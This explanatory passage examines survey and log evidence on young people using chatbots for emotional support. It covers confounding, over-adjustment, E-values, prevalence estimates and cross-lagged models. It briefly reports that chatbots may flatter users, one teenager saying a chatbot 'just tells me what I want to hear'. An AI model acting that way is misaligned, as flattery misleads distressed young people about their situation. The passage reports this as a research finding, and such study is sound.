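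Epidemiologists call adjustment for a mediator *over-adjustment*. *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies* (Schisterman, Cole and Platt, 2009) illustrates it with about 10 million American births. Babies whose mothers smoked were 2.49 times as likely as others to die within 28 days. Adjusting for birth weight lowered the ratio to 2.03. Smoking can restrict growth in the womb, which lowers birth weight and can also contribute to death, so the adjusted figure probably leaves out some of the harm from smoking.

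Over-adjustment can also exaggerate harm. In *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) simulated data in which better-educated women had a breast cancer risk 2 percentage points higher than other women. Adjusting for smoking raised the difference to 13 points, because education made the simulated women less likely to smoke and the adjustment removed this benefit from the comparison.

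Yan notes that some studies found chatbots reduced loneliness in the short term, though the evidence is limited. If confiding in a chatbot made students somewhat less lonely, adjusting for loneliness would remove that benefit from the estimate and make chatbots look worse than they are.

Adjusting for a mediator can introduce another distortion. If chatbot use makes students feel that they matter less, a comparison of only students who feel unimportant would include some affective users who feel that way because of the chatbot. The non-users would all have other reasons, such as bullying. They would therefore be more likely to have been bullied, and the distress from bullying would mask some of the chatbot's effect.

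For these reasons, the true effect may lie outside the range of 1.26 to 1.98. Adjusting the ratio only for demographic factors would avoid the problem of mediators, since chatbots can't change a student's age, but it would not remove any confounding by earlier loneliness. A better solution is to measure loneliness before students start using chatbots, which requires following them over time.

### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

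Even if loneliness and mattering are confounders, the researchers may have missed others. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the *E-value* to show how much this could matter. The E-value is the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the supposed cause and the outcome, beyond the factors already adjusted for, to explain a ratio away completely.

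The calculation starts with two ratios. In the Ontario study, one would be how many times more common the hidden factor is among affective users than among other students (*a*). The other would be how many times more common emotional problems are among students with the factor than among those without it (*b*). The most that such a factor could inflate the observed ratio is

*a* × *b* ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)

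If bullying were twice as common among affective users and doubled the prevalence of emotional problems, it could inflate the ratio by a factor of at most 2 × 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33. That could fully explain a ratio of 1.26, but not one of 1.98.

To get the E-value, VanderWeele and Ding set *a* and *b* equal and find the value at which this formula gives the observed ratio, RR. The solution is

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

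For the raw and adjusted Ontario ratios, this gives

1.98 + √(1.98 × 0.98) ≈ 3.4

1.26 + √(1.26 × 0.26) ≈ 1.8

VanderWeele and Ding recommend also calculating an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. For the raw ratio, that end is 1.91 and its E-value is about 3.2. The university gives no confidence interval for the adjusted ratio.

The E-value of 3.4 refers to the ratio before any adjustment, so it counts age, gender and loneliness as unmeasured. Adjusting for these and the other measured factors lowered the ratio to 1.26. The E-value is therefore less reassuring than it seems, even though few single factors more than triple both chatbot use and distress.

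The adjusted ratio's E-value of 1.8 is low, meaning a fairly weak unmeasured confounder could explain the link. VanderWeele and Ding consider the case for a causal effect much weaker in a study of breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia, which also has an E-value of 1.8, than in a study of infant deaths with an E-value of 7.2.

One of the two associations can be weaker than the E-value if the other is sufficiently stronger. Earlier distress is an obvious candidate, because distress often persists and a one-off survey doesn't record when it began. If earlier distress were 1.5 times as common among affective users, it would need to make present distress about 2.6 times as likely to explain away 1.26. That seems easy to reach, though adjusting for loneliness and mattering makes it somewhat harder by already removing some of the influence of earlier distress.

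There could also be several hidden factors, such as bullying, family conflict, poor access to care and heavy time online. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, caution that with several unmeasured confounders even a large E-value may provide little evidence of causation. With three or four important ones, they write, researchers probably can't get a reasonable estimate from the data.

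A low E-value doesn't prove that chatbots are harmless, because a real but small effect also has a low E-value. The E-value doesn't account for measurement errors or for which students took part, either. If adjusting for loneliness and mattering hid part of an effect, the E-value of 1.8 was calculated from the wrong ratio.

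## How many young people use chatbots for emotional support

### Estimates from American surveys

In the Ontario study, about 21% of students were affective users. Surveys of young Americans in 2025 and 2026 produced figures from 12% to nearly two-thirds. Most of that range seems to come from differences in what the researchers asked and whom they counted.

In a RAND survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025, 13.1% said they had turned to generative AI for advice or help at times when they were sad, nervous or angry (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*). The researchers avoided clinical language because some respondents were only 12. About half of the people RAND contacted took part.

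The share was 22.2% among 18- to 21-year-olds, who make up 37% of the population the survey represents. Among 12- to 17-year-olds it must therefore have been about 8%:

(13.1 − 0.37 × 22.2) ÷ 0.63 ≈ 7.8%

Only 147 respondents were 18 or older, so the figure for that group could easily be 6 or 7 percentage points too high or too low.

RAND surveyed another 1,009 people in the same age range in November 2025. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.2% of them had asked a chatbot for such advice. RAND's press release, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), describes the increase from the earlier survey as growth of more than 40% in a year, though the surveys were only about nine months apart.

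The second survey also added "stressed" to the list of feelings. A student with three assignments due might call herself stressed but not sad, angry or nervous. According to AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026), RAND also named Meta AI and Character.AI among its examples of chatbots, which it hadn't done in the first survey. Use probably grew, but these changes may explain some of the reported increase.

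The Pew survey by McClain and colleagues took place in September and October 2025 and covered only 13- to 17-year-olds. It found that 12% had ever used a chatbot "to get emotional support or advice" and 16% had used one for casual conversation. The 12% figure is fairly close to the 8% that RAND's first survey implies for a similar age group.

Common Sense Media found a much higher figure in its March 2026 survey of 9- to 17-year-olds. Of those who used AI, 37% had used it for "discussing your feelings or personal problems". Since 86% used AI, that is about 32% of all the children. The same calculation gives about 23% of 9- to 12-year-olds and 38% of 13- to 17-year-olds. The figure for the older group is three times what Pew found for the same ages less than six months earlier.

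Use can't have tripled that quickly without RAND finding a similar rise, so differences in the surveys' questions probably explain much of the gap. A boy who asks a chatbot whether a friend's message sounds annoyed is discussing a personal problem, but he might not call it getting emotional support. Common Sense Media also asked how often children did this and offered "less than once a month" as an answer, which may have reminded some of a single occasion. Its definition of AI includes search summaries, so a girl who typed "why do I feel left out" into Google and read the summary could count too.

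### How often they do it and whom they tell

In RAND's first survey, 65.5% of those who had asked for such advice did so at least monthly. In the second, only 42.8% did. As a share of all respondents, monthly use hardly changed:

13.1% × 0.655 ≈ 8.6%

19.2% × 0.428 ≈ 8.2%

All the growth was among people who asked for advice less than once a month, whose share of respondents rose from about 4.5% to 11%. Many of them may have only just tried it, or the word "stressed" may have brought in people whose reasons for asking were milder and came up less often. Only about 1% of respondents asked daily or almost daily. Common Sense Media asked a broader question, and its figures imply that about 20% of children discussed feelings or problems with AI at least monthly and 4% did so daily.

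More than half of the users in RAND's second survey asked for such advice less than once a month. Use this infrequent makes it even harder to believe that harm from chatbots caused the whole raw gap in Ontario.

In the second RAND survey, 63.3% of users had told nobody about their use. AJMC reports that 28.0% had told friends and 16.4% had told trusted adults, such as parents, teachers or physicians. These are presumably percentages of all users, because if they covered only those who had told someone, more than half of that group would be unaccounted for. If so, about five in six users had not told an adult they trusted.

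A survey of parents would therefore miss most affective use. Parents underestimate even ordinary chatbot use. McClain and colleagues found that about half of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. Young people who hide affective use from everyone they know may also hide it from a survey, especially one that reaches them through their parents, as Pew's did. But Common Sense Media's pollster also invited children through their parents, according to SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026), so recruiting through parents can't explain why Common Sense Media's figure is so much higher than Pew's.

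When Common Sense Media asked children whom they would talk to first about feelings or personal problems, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among those who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, 16% chose a chatbot, compared with 2% of those who rated it at 9 or 10. As in Ontario, the survey can't show whether the unhappiness or the preference for a chatbot came first.

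### Why they turn to chatbots and how they feel afterwards

Surgo Health, an American research company, surveyed 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 online and by telephone in October and November 2025. According to The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026), 12% of those who reported mental health struggles had used generative AI for mental health support. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* gives the same 12% as a share of all users. The Jed Foundation helped design the questions, so its version is more likely to be right. If four in ten respondents reported struggles, for example, 12% of them would be about 5% of all respondents.

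On either reading, no more than about 160 people described their reasons and experiences. They reported greater barriers to professional care, including cost, a lack of support from parents or carers, and not knowing that help was available. Many found AI easier to talk to than the people in their lives, and didn't want to burden those people. These answers fit the explanation that distress and poor access to care lead young people to chatbots. They don't necessarily conflict with RAND's finding that chatbot use was more common among those who had spoken to a physician about their mental health, because someone can talk to a family doctor and still be unable to afford a therapist.

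Surgo classed 9% of the sample as "emotionally entangled superusers", people who turn to AI for connection and coping when they lack support offline. MindSite News reports that bullied respondents were 3.6 times as likely as others to be in this group. This supports the idea that bullying accounts for some of the link between chatbot use and distress, at least among heavy users.

The surveys disagree about how well chatbots help. In both RAND surveys, more than nine in ten users rated the advice somewhat or very helpful. In Surgo's survey, short-term relief was common, but about half described the support they got as neutral to negative. One respondent complained, "It just tells me what I want to hear." RAND's researchers suspect that chatbots' tendency to flatter users may have raised the helpfulness ratings. Both results can also be true, since advice can calm someone briefly without helping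 them over the next few months.

People who used AI in place of professional care were more likely to have neutral or negative experiences than those who used it alongside other support. Chatbots may be a poor substitute for care, or people without care may have had worse problems to begin with. Surgo's survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no comparable group that didn't use chatbots.

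Most of these users (69%) relied only on general-purpose chatbots, and 41% did not report that the AI had encouraged them to get professional help. In Common Sense Media's survey, 61% of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI had never received information from a chatbot about where to get mental health support, though many of them may not have needed it. Lonely children were somewhat more likely to have received it.

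### What phone and tablet records add

Maheux and colleagues got their logs from Aura, a parental monitoring app that recorded typing in AI apps through a special on-screen keyboard and detected connections to ChatGPT. The logs cover 6,488 children aged 4 to 17 from September 2024 to the start of April 2025.

Of the children, 31.9% had used an AI app. The share rose from 9.4% at ages 8 and 9 to 20.5% at 10 to 12 and 50.4% at 15 to 17. Users averaged two to three minutes a day, but a few heavy users pulled that figure up. The median user spent about 11 seconds a day, while the heaviest averaged nearly three hours. Few survey respondents could estimate such amounts accurately.

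The logs also record the use of companion chatbots, which a teenager might be embarrassed to report. Of the 17 AI apps with at least ten users, developers marketed seven for companionship. The most popular, PolyBuzz, had 172 users. The seven together had 423, but this counts a child once for each app, so between 2.7% and 6.5% of the children had used at least one. ChatGPT had 1,632 users, and if children mostly confide in it, a count of companion apps will miss most affective use.

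Maheux and colleagues did not examine what children typed, and the time of day does not reliably show whether they wanted emotional support. Among 15- to 17-year-olds, 22.2% had used an AI app between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. at least once, but they may have been doing schoolwork.

The logs leave out chatbots used in a web browser, spoken conversations, and assistants inside other apps, such as Snapchat's My AI, which RAND included in its examples. They also wouldn't show what children do on school computers without Aura, and 44% of the AI users in Common Sense Media's survey used AI on school devices. The families had chosen to install monitoring software, and a child who knows about it may discuss private matters elsewhere. Maheux and colleagues think their figures are probably too low for reasons like these.

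This helps explain why only 20.5% of the 10- to 12-year-olds in the logs had used any AI app for any purpose, while about 23% of the 9- to 12-year-olds in Common Sense Media's survey reported discussing feelings or problems with AI. The survey took place about a year later and included browsers and search summaries, but the gap is still a reason to treat the survey's figure for young children cautiously.

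### Why the estimates differ so much

*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review in which the share of AI users who turned to it for mental health ranged from 3% to 70%. One of the highest figures for young people comes from a Jed Foundation survey of schoolchildren, reported in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That wording includes students who chat with a companion for fun.

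Even within a single survey, the figure depends on the wording of the question. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, a summary of an earlier survey, reports that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, and about a third had used one for social interaction and relationships. Only 12% of the same teenagers had used one for emotional or mental health support, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*.

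| Source | Ages | Date | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | 12–21 | Feb–Mar 2025 | Advice or help from generative AI when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| McBain and colleagues | 12–21 | Nov 2025 | Advice or help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| McClain and colleagues | 13–17 | Sept–Oct 2025 | Emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
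| The Jed Foundation, on Surgo Health's survey | 13–24 | Oct–Nov 2025 | Mental health support from generative AI | 12% of those with mental health struggles |
| Common Sense Media | 9–17 | Mar 2026 | Discussing feelings or personal problems with any AI | About 32% |
| Common Sense Media | 9–17 | Mar 2026 | The same, at least monthly | About 20% |
| Bonnesen and colleagues (Ontario) | About 9–18 | May 2025–Mar 2026 | Emotional support, or advice on getting along with other people | 21.1% |

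The percentages also depend on which group is in the denominator. Pew's 12% is a share of all teenagers. Only 64% of teenagers used chatbots, so the share among teenage chatbot users is about 19%. Quoting that 19% beside RAND's 19.2% would make two quite different results look the same.

Samples of young adults tend to give higher figures than samples of teenagers. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports a share well above the 12% Pew had found among teenagers a few months earlier. Figures also vary widely between student samples. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that 40% of a group of first-year applied psychology students had used chatbots for mental health support, compared with 5% in an American student sample from early 2024. Psychology students may be unusually interested in such tools, and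 chatbots had become more popular since early 2024.

Estimates based on the conversations themselves depend just as much on definitions. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection that isn't limited to young people. The share was 0.21% counting only conversations in which a real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem, and 4.90%, or 23 times as high, counting all those with any mental health content.

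The higher figure, 4.90%, may be inflated. In a comparison with human readers, the model wrongly flagged about 5% of the conversations that were not about mental health, and errors at that rate alone could produce a figure near 4.90%. Both percentages are shares of conversations, so they can't be compared with survey results, which are shares of people. A girl who asks about a break-up in one of her 200 conversations would count in a survey as someone who uses chatbots for emotional support, but only 0.5% of her conversations are for that purpose.

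### Comparing the Ontario figure with the others

Ontario's 21.1% is higher than the figures from Pew and RAND and lower than Common Sense Media's. It is also higher than one might expect given the students' ages, which averaged about 13, while RAND's sample extends to 21. But the Ontario question also covered advice on getting along with people, so it could count students who felt fine and whom RAND's wording would leave out. The Ontario survey also continued until March 2026, a year after RAND's first survey. The figures therefore aren't evidence that young Canadians confide in chatbots more than young Americans do.

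The wording of a survey question can affect the measured link with emotional problems as well as the number of users. RAND counted only people who asked for help while feeling bad. Someone who is sad every week has many more chances to do that than someone who is sad twice a year, so a link with distress would appear even if both were equally likely to open a chatbot on any given sad day. The part of the Ontario question about getting along with people is less affected, because students can want such advice in any mood.

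On the other hand, including those students may have made the Ontario link look weaker than the link for emotional support alone. Suppose a quarter of the affective users had only wanted advice about other people and were no more distressed than non-users. The share above the clinical threshold among the remaining three-quarters would then be

(57.7 − 0.25 × 29.2) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 67%

and the prevalence ratio would be 2.3 instead of 1.98. If half had only wanted such advice, the share among the rest would have to be about 86%, which seems too high. So either fewer than half of the users wanted only advice about other people, or those who did were also more distressed than non-users.

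## Other surveys that measured mental health

Several other teams have asked the same people about both AI use and mental health. The teams that asked about emotional support found that users had worse mental health on average than other people, as in Ontario. But few have published a figure directly comparable with Ontario's ratio of 1.98.

### The same link in other groups

The Jed Foundation (2026) surveyed more than 5,500 American middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026, at 21 schools and school districts enrolled in its programmes. Students who used AI for emotional support, problem-solving advice or companionship, or when they felt bad, were more likely to have poor mental health, were lonelier and had a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behaviours. The foundation's preview of the results doesn't give the size of these links or mention adjusting for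 other factors, so the links could be stronger or weaker than those found in Ontario.

Part of the link with suicidal history probably reflects distress that came before chatbot use, as reverse causation predicts, because some of that history is older than the chatbots. A 17-year-old who answered in January 2026 was 13 or 14 when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If she first had suicidal thoughts at 12, ChatGPT can't have caused them. However, the preview doesn't date the thoughts or attempts, and a 12-year-old's could all have come after ChatGPT's release.

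Nearly three in five students had used AI when sad, stressed or lonely, almost three times Ontario's share of affective users. Some of this use may resemble what two teenagers described to NPR. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK? Will my GPA still be fine?" McKenzie Craig, 17, gets a chatbot to prioritise her tasks when she feels overwhelmed. Counting people like Craig, who want practical help rather than reassurance, as emotional users would tend to weaken any link with poor mental health.

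In its July preview, the foundation reported that four in five students used some type of AI. In October, NPR reported from the finished study that 90% had used a chatbot. Chatbots are a type of AI, so the two figures conflict unless the foundation changed its definitions or sample. The preview's percentages are therefore best treated as approximate.

In England, a University of Oxford team led by Hannah Okechukwu found far fewer users. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, reports that 662 of 24,132 students, or 2.7%, had used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support in the past year. Use was concentrated among students facing more psychological or social hardship, and among minority ethnic and gender-diverse students.

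Okechukwu's team used data from the OxWell Student Survey, which students completed online at school between February and May 2025. *OxWell 2025*, by Fazel and Patel, describes the whole survey, which covered more than 35,000 students aged 9 to 18 and measured anxiety and depression with the 25-item RCADS-25 questionnaire. Okechukwu's team used only the answers from secondary schools and further education colleges, mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool.

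Bonnesen and colleagues compared how many users and non-users were distressed. Okechukwu's team instead examined which students were users, with statistical models that included ten factors at once: gender, school stage, ethnicity, neurodivergence (such as autism or ADHD), depression and anxiety symptoms, past self-harm, bullying, loneliness, food insecurity, and parents' mental health and substance use. Neither the University of Ottawa nor Medical Dialogues lists bullying, food insecurity or parents' problems among the Ontario adjustments, so the English study accounted for some confounders that the Ontario team may have missed.

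Nearly 8,000 English students stopped before they reached the questions about support, but this can't explain why the English figure is so much lower than Ontario's. To bring the share among all 32,102 participants up to 21.1%, about 77% of those who stopped would have to be chatbot users:

(0.211 × 32,102 − 662) ÷ 7,970 ≈ 77%

The wording of the question is a more likely reason. Students chose from a list of sources of mental health support that ranged from websites to clinical services, and they may not have thought advice about a quarrel with a friend belonged on it. Even similar descriptions can produce very different figures, though. The Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* reports that one in four of nearly 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales had turned to AI chatbots for mental health support, about nine times the share in Okechukwu's study. The English users may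 therefore be unusually troubled, or unusually aware of seeking help, and their experiences may not be typical of people who ask a chatbot about a bad day.

The University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) describes a survey of 2,020 of the university's students. One in four had used generative AI for mental health support in the previous six months, compared with more than a third of those with very low wellbeing. This difference also links AI use to poorer mental health, but it looks smaller than the one in Ontario. If a fifth of the Bath students had very low wellbeing and 36% of that group had used AI for support, about 22% of the rest would have done so too. Students with very low wellbeing would then be about 1.6 times as likely as others to use AI for support, while the distressed students in Ontario were about 2.5 times as likely. Students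 interested in the subject may also have been more willing to answer the Bath survey.

### Emotional use and heavy use

People who confide in chatbots also tend to use AI a lot for other things, so a link between confiding and distress might reflect heavy use in general rather than the emotional conversations. The clearest test is a study that measured emotional use and other use separately in the same people.

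*Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,379 students recruited through online advertisements at several Chinese universities. The students, who were 22 on average, rated how often they used chatbots for learning and for companionship, from 1 (never) to 7 (several times a day). They also filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-question checklist of depressive symptoms over the past two weeks, scored from 0 to 27.

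Depression scores had a correlation of 0.17 with using chatbots for companionship and only 0.02 with using them for learning. Even 0.17 is weak, because depression scores then account for only about 3% of the variation in companionship use. But with this many students, the difference between the two correlations is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Students who often used chatbots for learning also tended to use them for companionship, with a correlation of 0.41. A *partial correlation* estimates how closely two measures are related among people who are alike on a third. For depression and companionship use among students with the same amount of learning use, it is

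(0.170 − 0.023 × 0.405) ÷ √((1 − 0.023²) × (1 − 0.405²)) ≈ 0.18

The link is just as strong, so heavy use for studying can't explain it. This fits the Ontario result, where a link with affective use remained after the researchers adjusted for functional use and other factors.

Another of Lai's measures, how far students thought chatbots could think, plan or feel, matters more. Students who gave higher ratings used chatbots more for companionship (a correlation of 0.39) and were also more depressed (0.24). Among students with similar beliefs about chatbots' minds, the same formula gives a correlation of about 0.09 between depression and companionship use, half the original. These beliefs could be a confounder if people who hold them are more prone to depression for some other reason. They could also come from long conversations with a chatbot. Neither the university nor Medical Dialogues mentions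 a measure like this in the Ontario study.

Functional use had a weak link with emotional problems in Ontario, while learning use had almost none with depression among the Chinese students. The difference may depend on which students use AI for study. The Chinese students averaged 5.6 out of 7 for learning use, so frequent use was common among them. In a class of 13-year-olds, the heaviest users may be the ones who are struggling. Learning use among the Chinese students did have a small correlation with loneliness (0.09).

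Among adults, heavy use of AI in general has a small association with depression. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) analysed an online survey of 20,847 people from April and May 2025. About one in ten used AI at least daily. After adjustment for sociodemographic factors, people who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher on the PHQ-9 than non-users (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.62). On this nine-item depression questionnaire, raising one answer by one step adds one point.

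Those who used AI several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than non-users, slightly below the once-a-day group. If AI use itself made people depressed, the heaviest users would probably be worse off than the others. The results show no sign of this, though the confidence intervals overlap so much that a modest increase is still possible.

Heavier users also had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. If 25% of non-users had such symptoms, about 30% of comparable heavier users would, a prevalence ratio of about 1.2. Ontario's adjusted ratio was similar, at 1.26, but the Ontario team also adjusted for loneliness and mattering. With only demographic adjustment, its ratio would presumably be higher.

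Of the purposes Perlis and colleagues examined, personal use had the strongest link with depression, at 0.31 points. This is weak support for the idea that emotional use matters most, because personal use includes things like asking for recipes, and 87% of those who used AI at least daily had some personal use. The link between AI use and depression was strongest among people aged 25 to 44 (1.22 points) and 45 to 64 (1.38 points), and weaker among those under 25. One would expect the opposite if chatbots were especially bad for young people, but daily use may be so common among young adults that it no longer distinguishes those who are struggling. The survey included nobody under 18, so it can't show whether teenagers differ.

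Daily users in the American survey were more likely to be men and to have higher education and income. These groups usually report less depression, so adjusting for these factors may have strengthened the link. In Ontario, by contrast, affective users were more likely to be girls, who usually report more distress, so adjusting for gender should have weakened the link.

The gaps in the three studies can be roughly compared in standard deviations. If scores followed bell curves, the raw gap in the Ontario survey would be about 0.75 standard deviations, and the fifth of Lai's students who used chatbots most for companionship would be about 0.3 standard deviations more depressed than the rest. If depression scores varied as much among American adults as among Lai's students, the once-a-day users in Perlis's survey would score a little under 0.2 standard deviations above non-users. This order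 fits the idea that the link is mainly with emotional use. But the studies also differ in age, country and questionnaire, so the comparison of purposes within Lai's sample is better evidence.

The Jed Foundation's results also suggest that heavy use alone doesn't explain emotional use. High school and rural students were more likely to use AI overall, but middle school and urban students were more likely to use it when sad, stressed or lonely. In Ontario, emotional use rose slightly with age, so the age pattern may depend on the question asked, or on whether the percentages are of all students or only of AI users.

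A link that is specific to emotional use makes some explanations less likely, such as the idea that heavy AI users in general tend to be unhappy. But it doesn't show whether distress leads to chatbot use or chatbot use worsens distress, since either could produce it. A depressed student has a reason to seek company from a chatbot but no special reason to ask it about statistics. And if confiding in chatbots is harmful, the harm would appear among the students who confide in them.

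### Whether chatbots replace or accompany human help

The Jed Foundation says that some students use AI in ways that replace human interaction or support. It reports that nearly a third of students used AI for relationship or problem-solving advice, and more than one in ten talked to it for companionship. These figures don't measure whether the students talked less to other people as a result.

In the English study, 92.1% of the students who had used a chatbot for mental health support had also received other support in the past year, and 46.1% had used formal health or social care services. About 52 students, or 0.2% of the sample, had relied on a chatbot alone. Dolan cites the 2023 round of the same survey, in which 27% of nearly 24,000 students had received mental health support within a year, most often from friends and family. Students who use chatbots for support therefore seem much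 more likely than average to get help from people, which fits the link McBain and colleagues found between chatbot use and talking to a physician about mental health.

The question's wording probably explains some of that contrast. Students who already have a counsellor, or who often discuss their mental health with friends, may be more likely to describe a conversation with ChatGPT as mental health support. Those who would never use that phrase may be the ones with no other help. The 92.1% applies to the 2.7% who ticked the box, and the share could be much lower among the one in four whom the Youth Endowment Fund counted.

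Measuring use over a whole year also doesn't show the order of events. Suppose a girl saw a school counsellor until December, lost her place, and started talking to ChatGPT in March. She would count as having used both, although the chatbot replaced the counsellor. To identify such cases, researchers would have to ask when each kind of help began and ended.

The 46.1% doesn't show whether users got as much professional help as equally distressed students who didn't use chatbots. In an invented example, half of users and 30% of non-users are distressed, 20% of each group see a professional, and everyone who sees one is distressed. Then 40% of distressed users see a professional, compared with 67% of distressed non-users, although the overall rates are equal. Such a gap could arise if chatbots led some users to think they didn't need a professional, or if people who couldn't get an appointment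 turned to a chatbot instead. The second explanation would fit the barriers to care that respondents described in Surgo Health's survey.

Young people who have human help may not have enough of it. In the English study, 63.2% of chatbot users wanted more support than they had received, a combination that Okechukwu found surprising. Inadequate help may lead students to try chatbots, or students with the most severe problems may try every source available and still need more. Either would produce a high figure even if the chatbots did some good.

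Of the students who rated the chatbots' support, 55.9% found it helpful, 12.8% found it unhelpful, and about 31% chose neither. Ratings were much higher in RAND's surveys, where more than nine in ten users called the advice at least somewhat helpful. A student who felt that a chatbot had helped a little might choose "somewhat helpful" in an American survey and "neither" in the English one.

Therapists may not know that their clients also use chatbots for support. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 42 of the 73 first-year psychology students who had used chatbots for this purpose were in psychological treatment or had been in the past, and 35 of those 42 had not told their therapist or counsellor about the conversations. Half of the 42 had only had treatment in the past, and some of them may have finished it before they first used a chatbot. Still, a therapist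 who doesn't know about the chatbot can't correct bad advice from it. This may affect how well chatbots and therapy work together, since The Jed Foundation reports better experiences when AI is part of a broader support system than when it is a substitute for care.

### Why similar surveys don't settle the cause

The main surveys compare as follows:

| Source | Sample | Mental health measure | Association | Adjusted for |
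|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnesen and colleagues | 39,761 Ontario students, grades 4–12 | Checklist of emotional problems | Prevalence ratio of 1.98 for affective use, 1.26 after adjustment | Demographics, loneliness, mattering, functional use |
| The Jed Foundation | Over 5,500 US middle and high school students | Mental health, loneliness, suicidal history | Worse among emotional users; no size given | None mentioned |
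| Dolan, on the Oxford study | 24,132 English students, mostly 11–18 | Symptoms of anxiety and depression, self-harm | Use concentrated among students facing more hardship | Ten factors together |
| University of Bath | 2,020 of its students | Wellbeing | Over a third of those with very low wellbeing were users, against a quarter overall | None; simple percentages |
| Lai and colleagues | 1,379 Chinese students aged 18–31 | PHQ-9 | Correlation of 0.17 for companionship, 0.02 for learning | None for these correlations |
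| Perlis and colleagues | 20,847 US adults | PHQ-9 | 1.08 points higher with once-a-day use | Sociodemographic factors |

Together these surveys covered about 94,000 people. Because they agree, the Ontario link is unlikely to come only from something peculiar to four school boards or one checklist. But all of them measured chatbot use and mental health at the same time, so surveying more people the same way would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't show which came first.

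The direction of the relationship in each study's model comes from the researchers' theory, not from the data. Perlis and colleagues treat AI use as the exposure and depression as the outcome. Okechukwu's team treats chatbot use as the outcome and distress as one of its possible predictors. Lai and colleagues propose that depression makes students lonely and that loneliness leads them to chatbots for companionship. Their model attributes about half of the link between depression and chatbot companionship to that path. But loneliness would also correlate with both if chatbot companionship made students lonelier and loneliness then made them depressed.

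The periods that the questions cover also don't show whether chatbot use or depression came first. The students in Lai's survey reported depressive symptoms from the past two weeks, and many had presumably been using chatbots for much longer. But depression often lasts for months or returns, so a student with a high score may already have been depressed when she started using chatbots.

Comparing surveys that adjust for different factors is not much help, because the extra factors may be confounders or mediators. The studies also use different questions and samples, so even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret.

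Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed Foundation's research, told NPR that the data don't show whether AI use contributes to poor mental health or distressed students turn to AI. A future survey could ask students when they first confided in a chatbot and when their problems began. This would help somewhat, but many people would struggle to remember either date, and someone who now feels bad may remember the past as worse than it was.

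## Studies that follow the same people over time

Researchers who question the same students twice don't have to rely on the students' memory of whether chatbot use or emotional problems came first, because they already have the earlier answers. Few teams have done this with chatbot users. Yan judged 16 of the 22 empirical publications in the review to be weak evidence on the direction of the link and the other six to be moderate. Most of the people in the studies below were adults.

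### How a cross-lagged model works

Researchers might ask a group of teenagers how distressed they are and how much they confide in chatbots, then ask again a year later. Those who confided more at the start may well be more distressed at the end, but many of them were probably distressed already. It is more useful to compare teenagers who were equally distressed at the start but used chatbots to different degrees. If the heavier users are more distressed a year later, their heavier use at least came before the change.

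The same answers also allow the opposite comparison. Among teenagers who used chatbots equally at the start, did the more distressed ones use them more a year later? A *cross-lagged panel model* makes both comparisons. With two waves (rounds of the survey), it consists of two equations:

later distress = *a* × earlier distress + *b* × earlier use

later use = *c* × earlier use + *d* × earlier distress

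The numbers *a* and *c* measure how stable distress and use are. The cross-lagged coefficients are *b*, which measures how well use predicts later distress among people who were equally distressed at first, and *d*, which measures how well distress predicts later use among people who used chatbots equally at first. Researchers usually express these two in standard deviations and write them as β. If β is 0.10 for *b* and two teenagers start out equally distressed, the one whose chatbot use was one standard deviation higher will on average end up 0.10 standard deviations more distressed.

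In an invented example, use and distress have a correlation of 0.30 in the first wave. Distress correlates at 0.60 with itself a year later, and use at 0.50. Early use correlates at 0.22 with later distress, and early distress at 0.30 with later use. The coefficients are then

*b* = (0.22 − 0.60 × 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.04

*d* = (0.30 − 0.50 × 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.16

Of the 0.22 correlation, 0.18 (0.60 × 0.30) would be expected even if chatbot use did no harm, because the users were more distressed to begin with and distress tends to last. In this example, distress predicts later chatbot use much better than use predicts later distress.

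### Why it can still mislead

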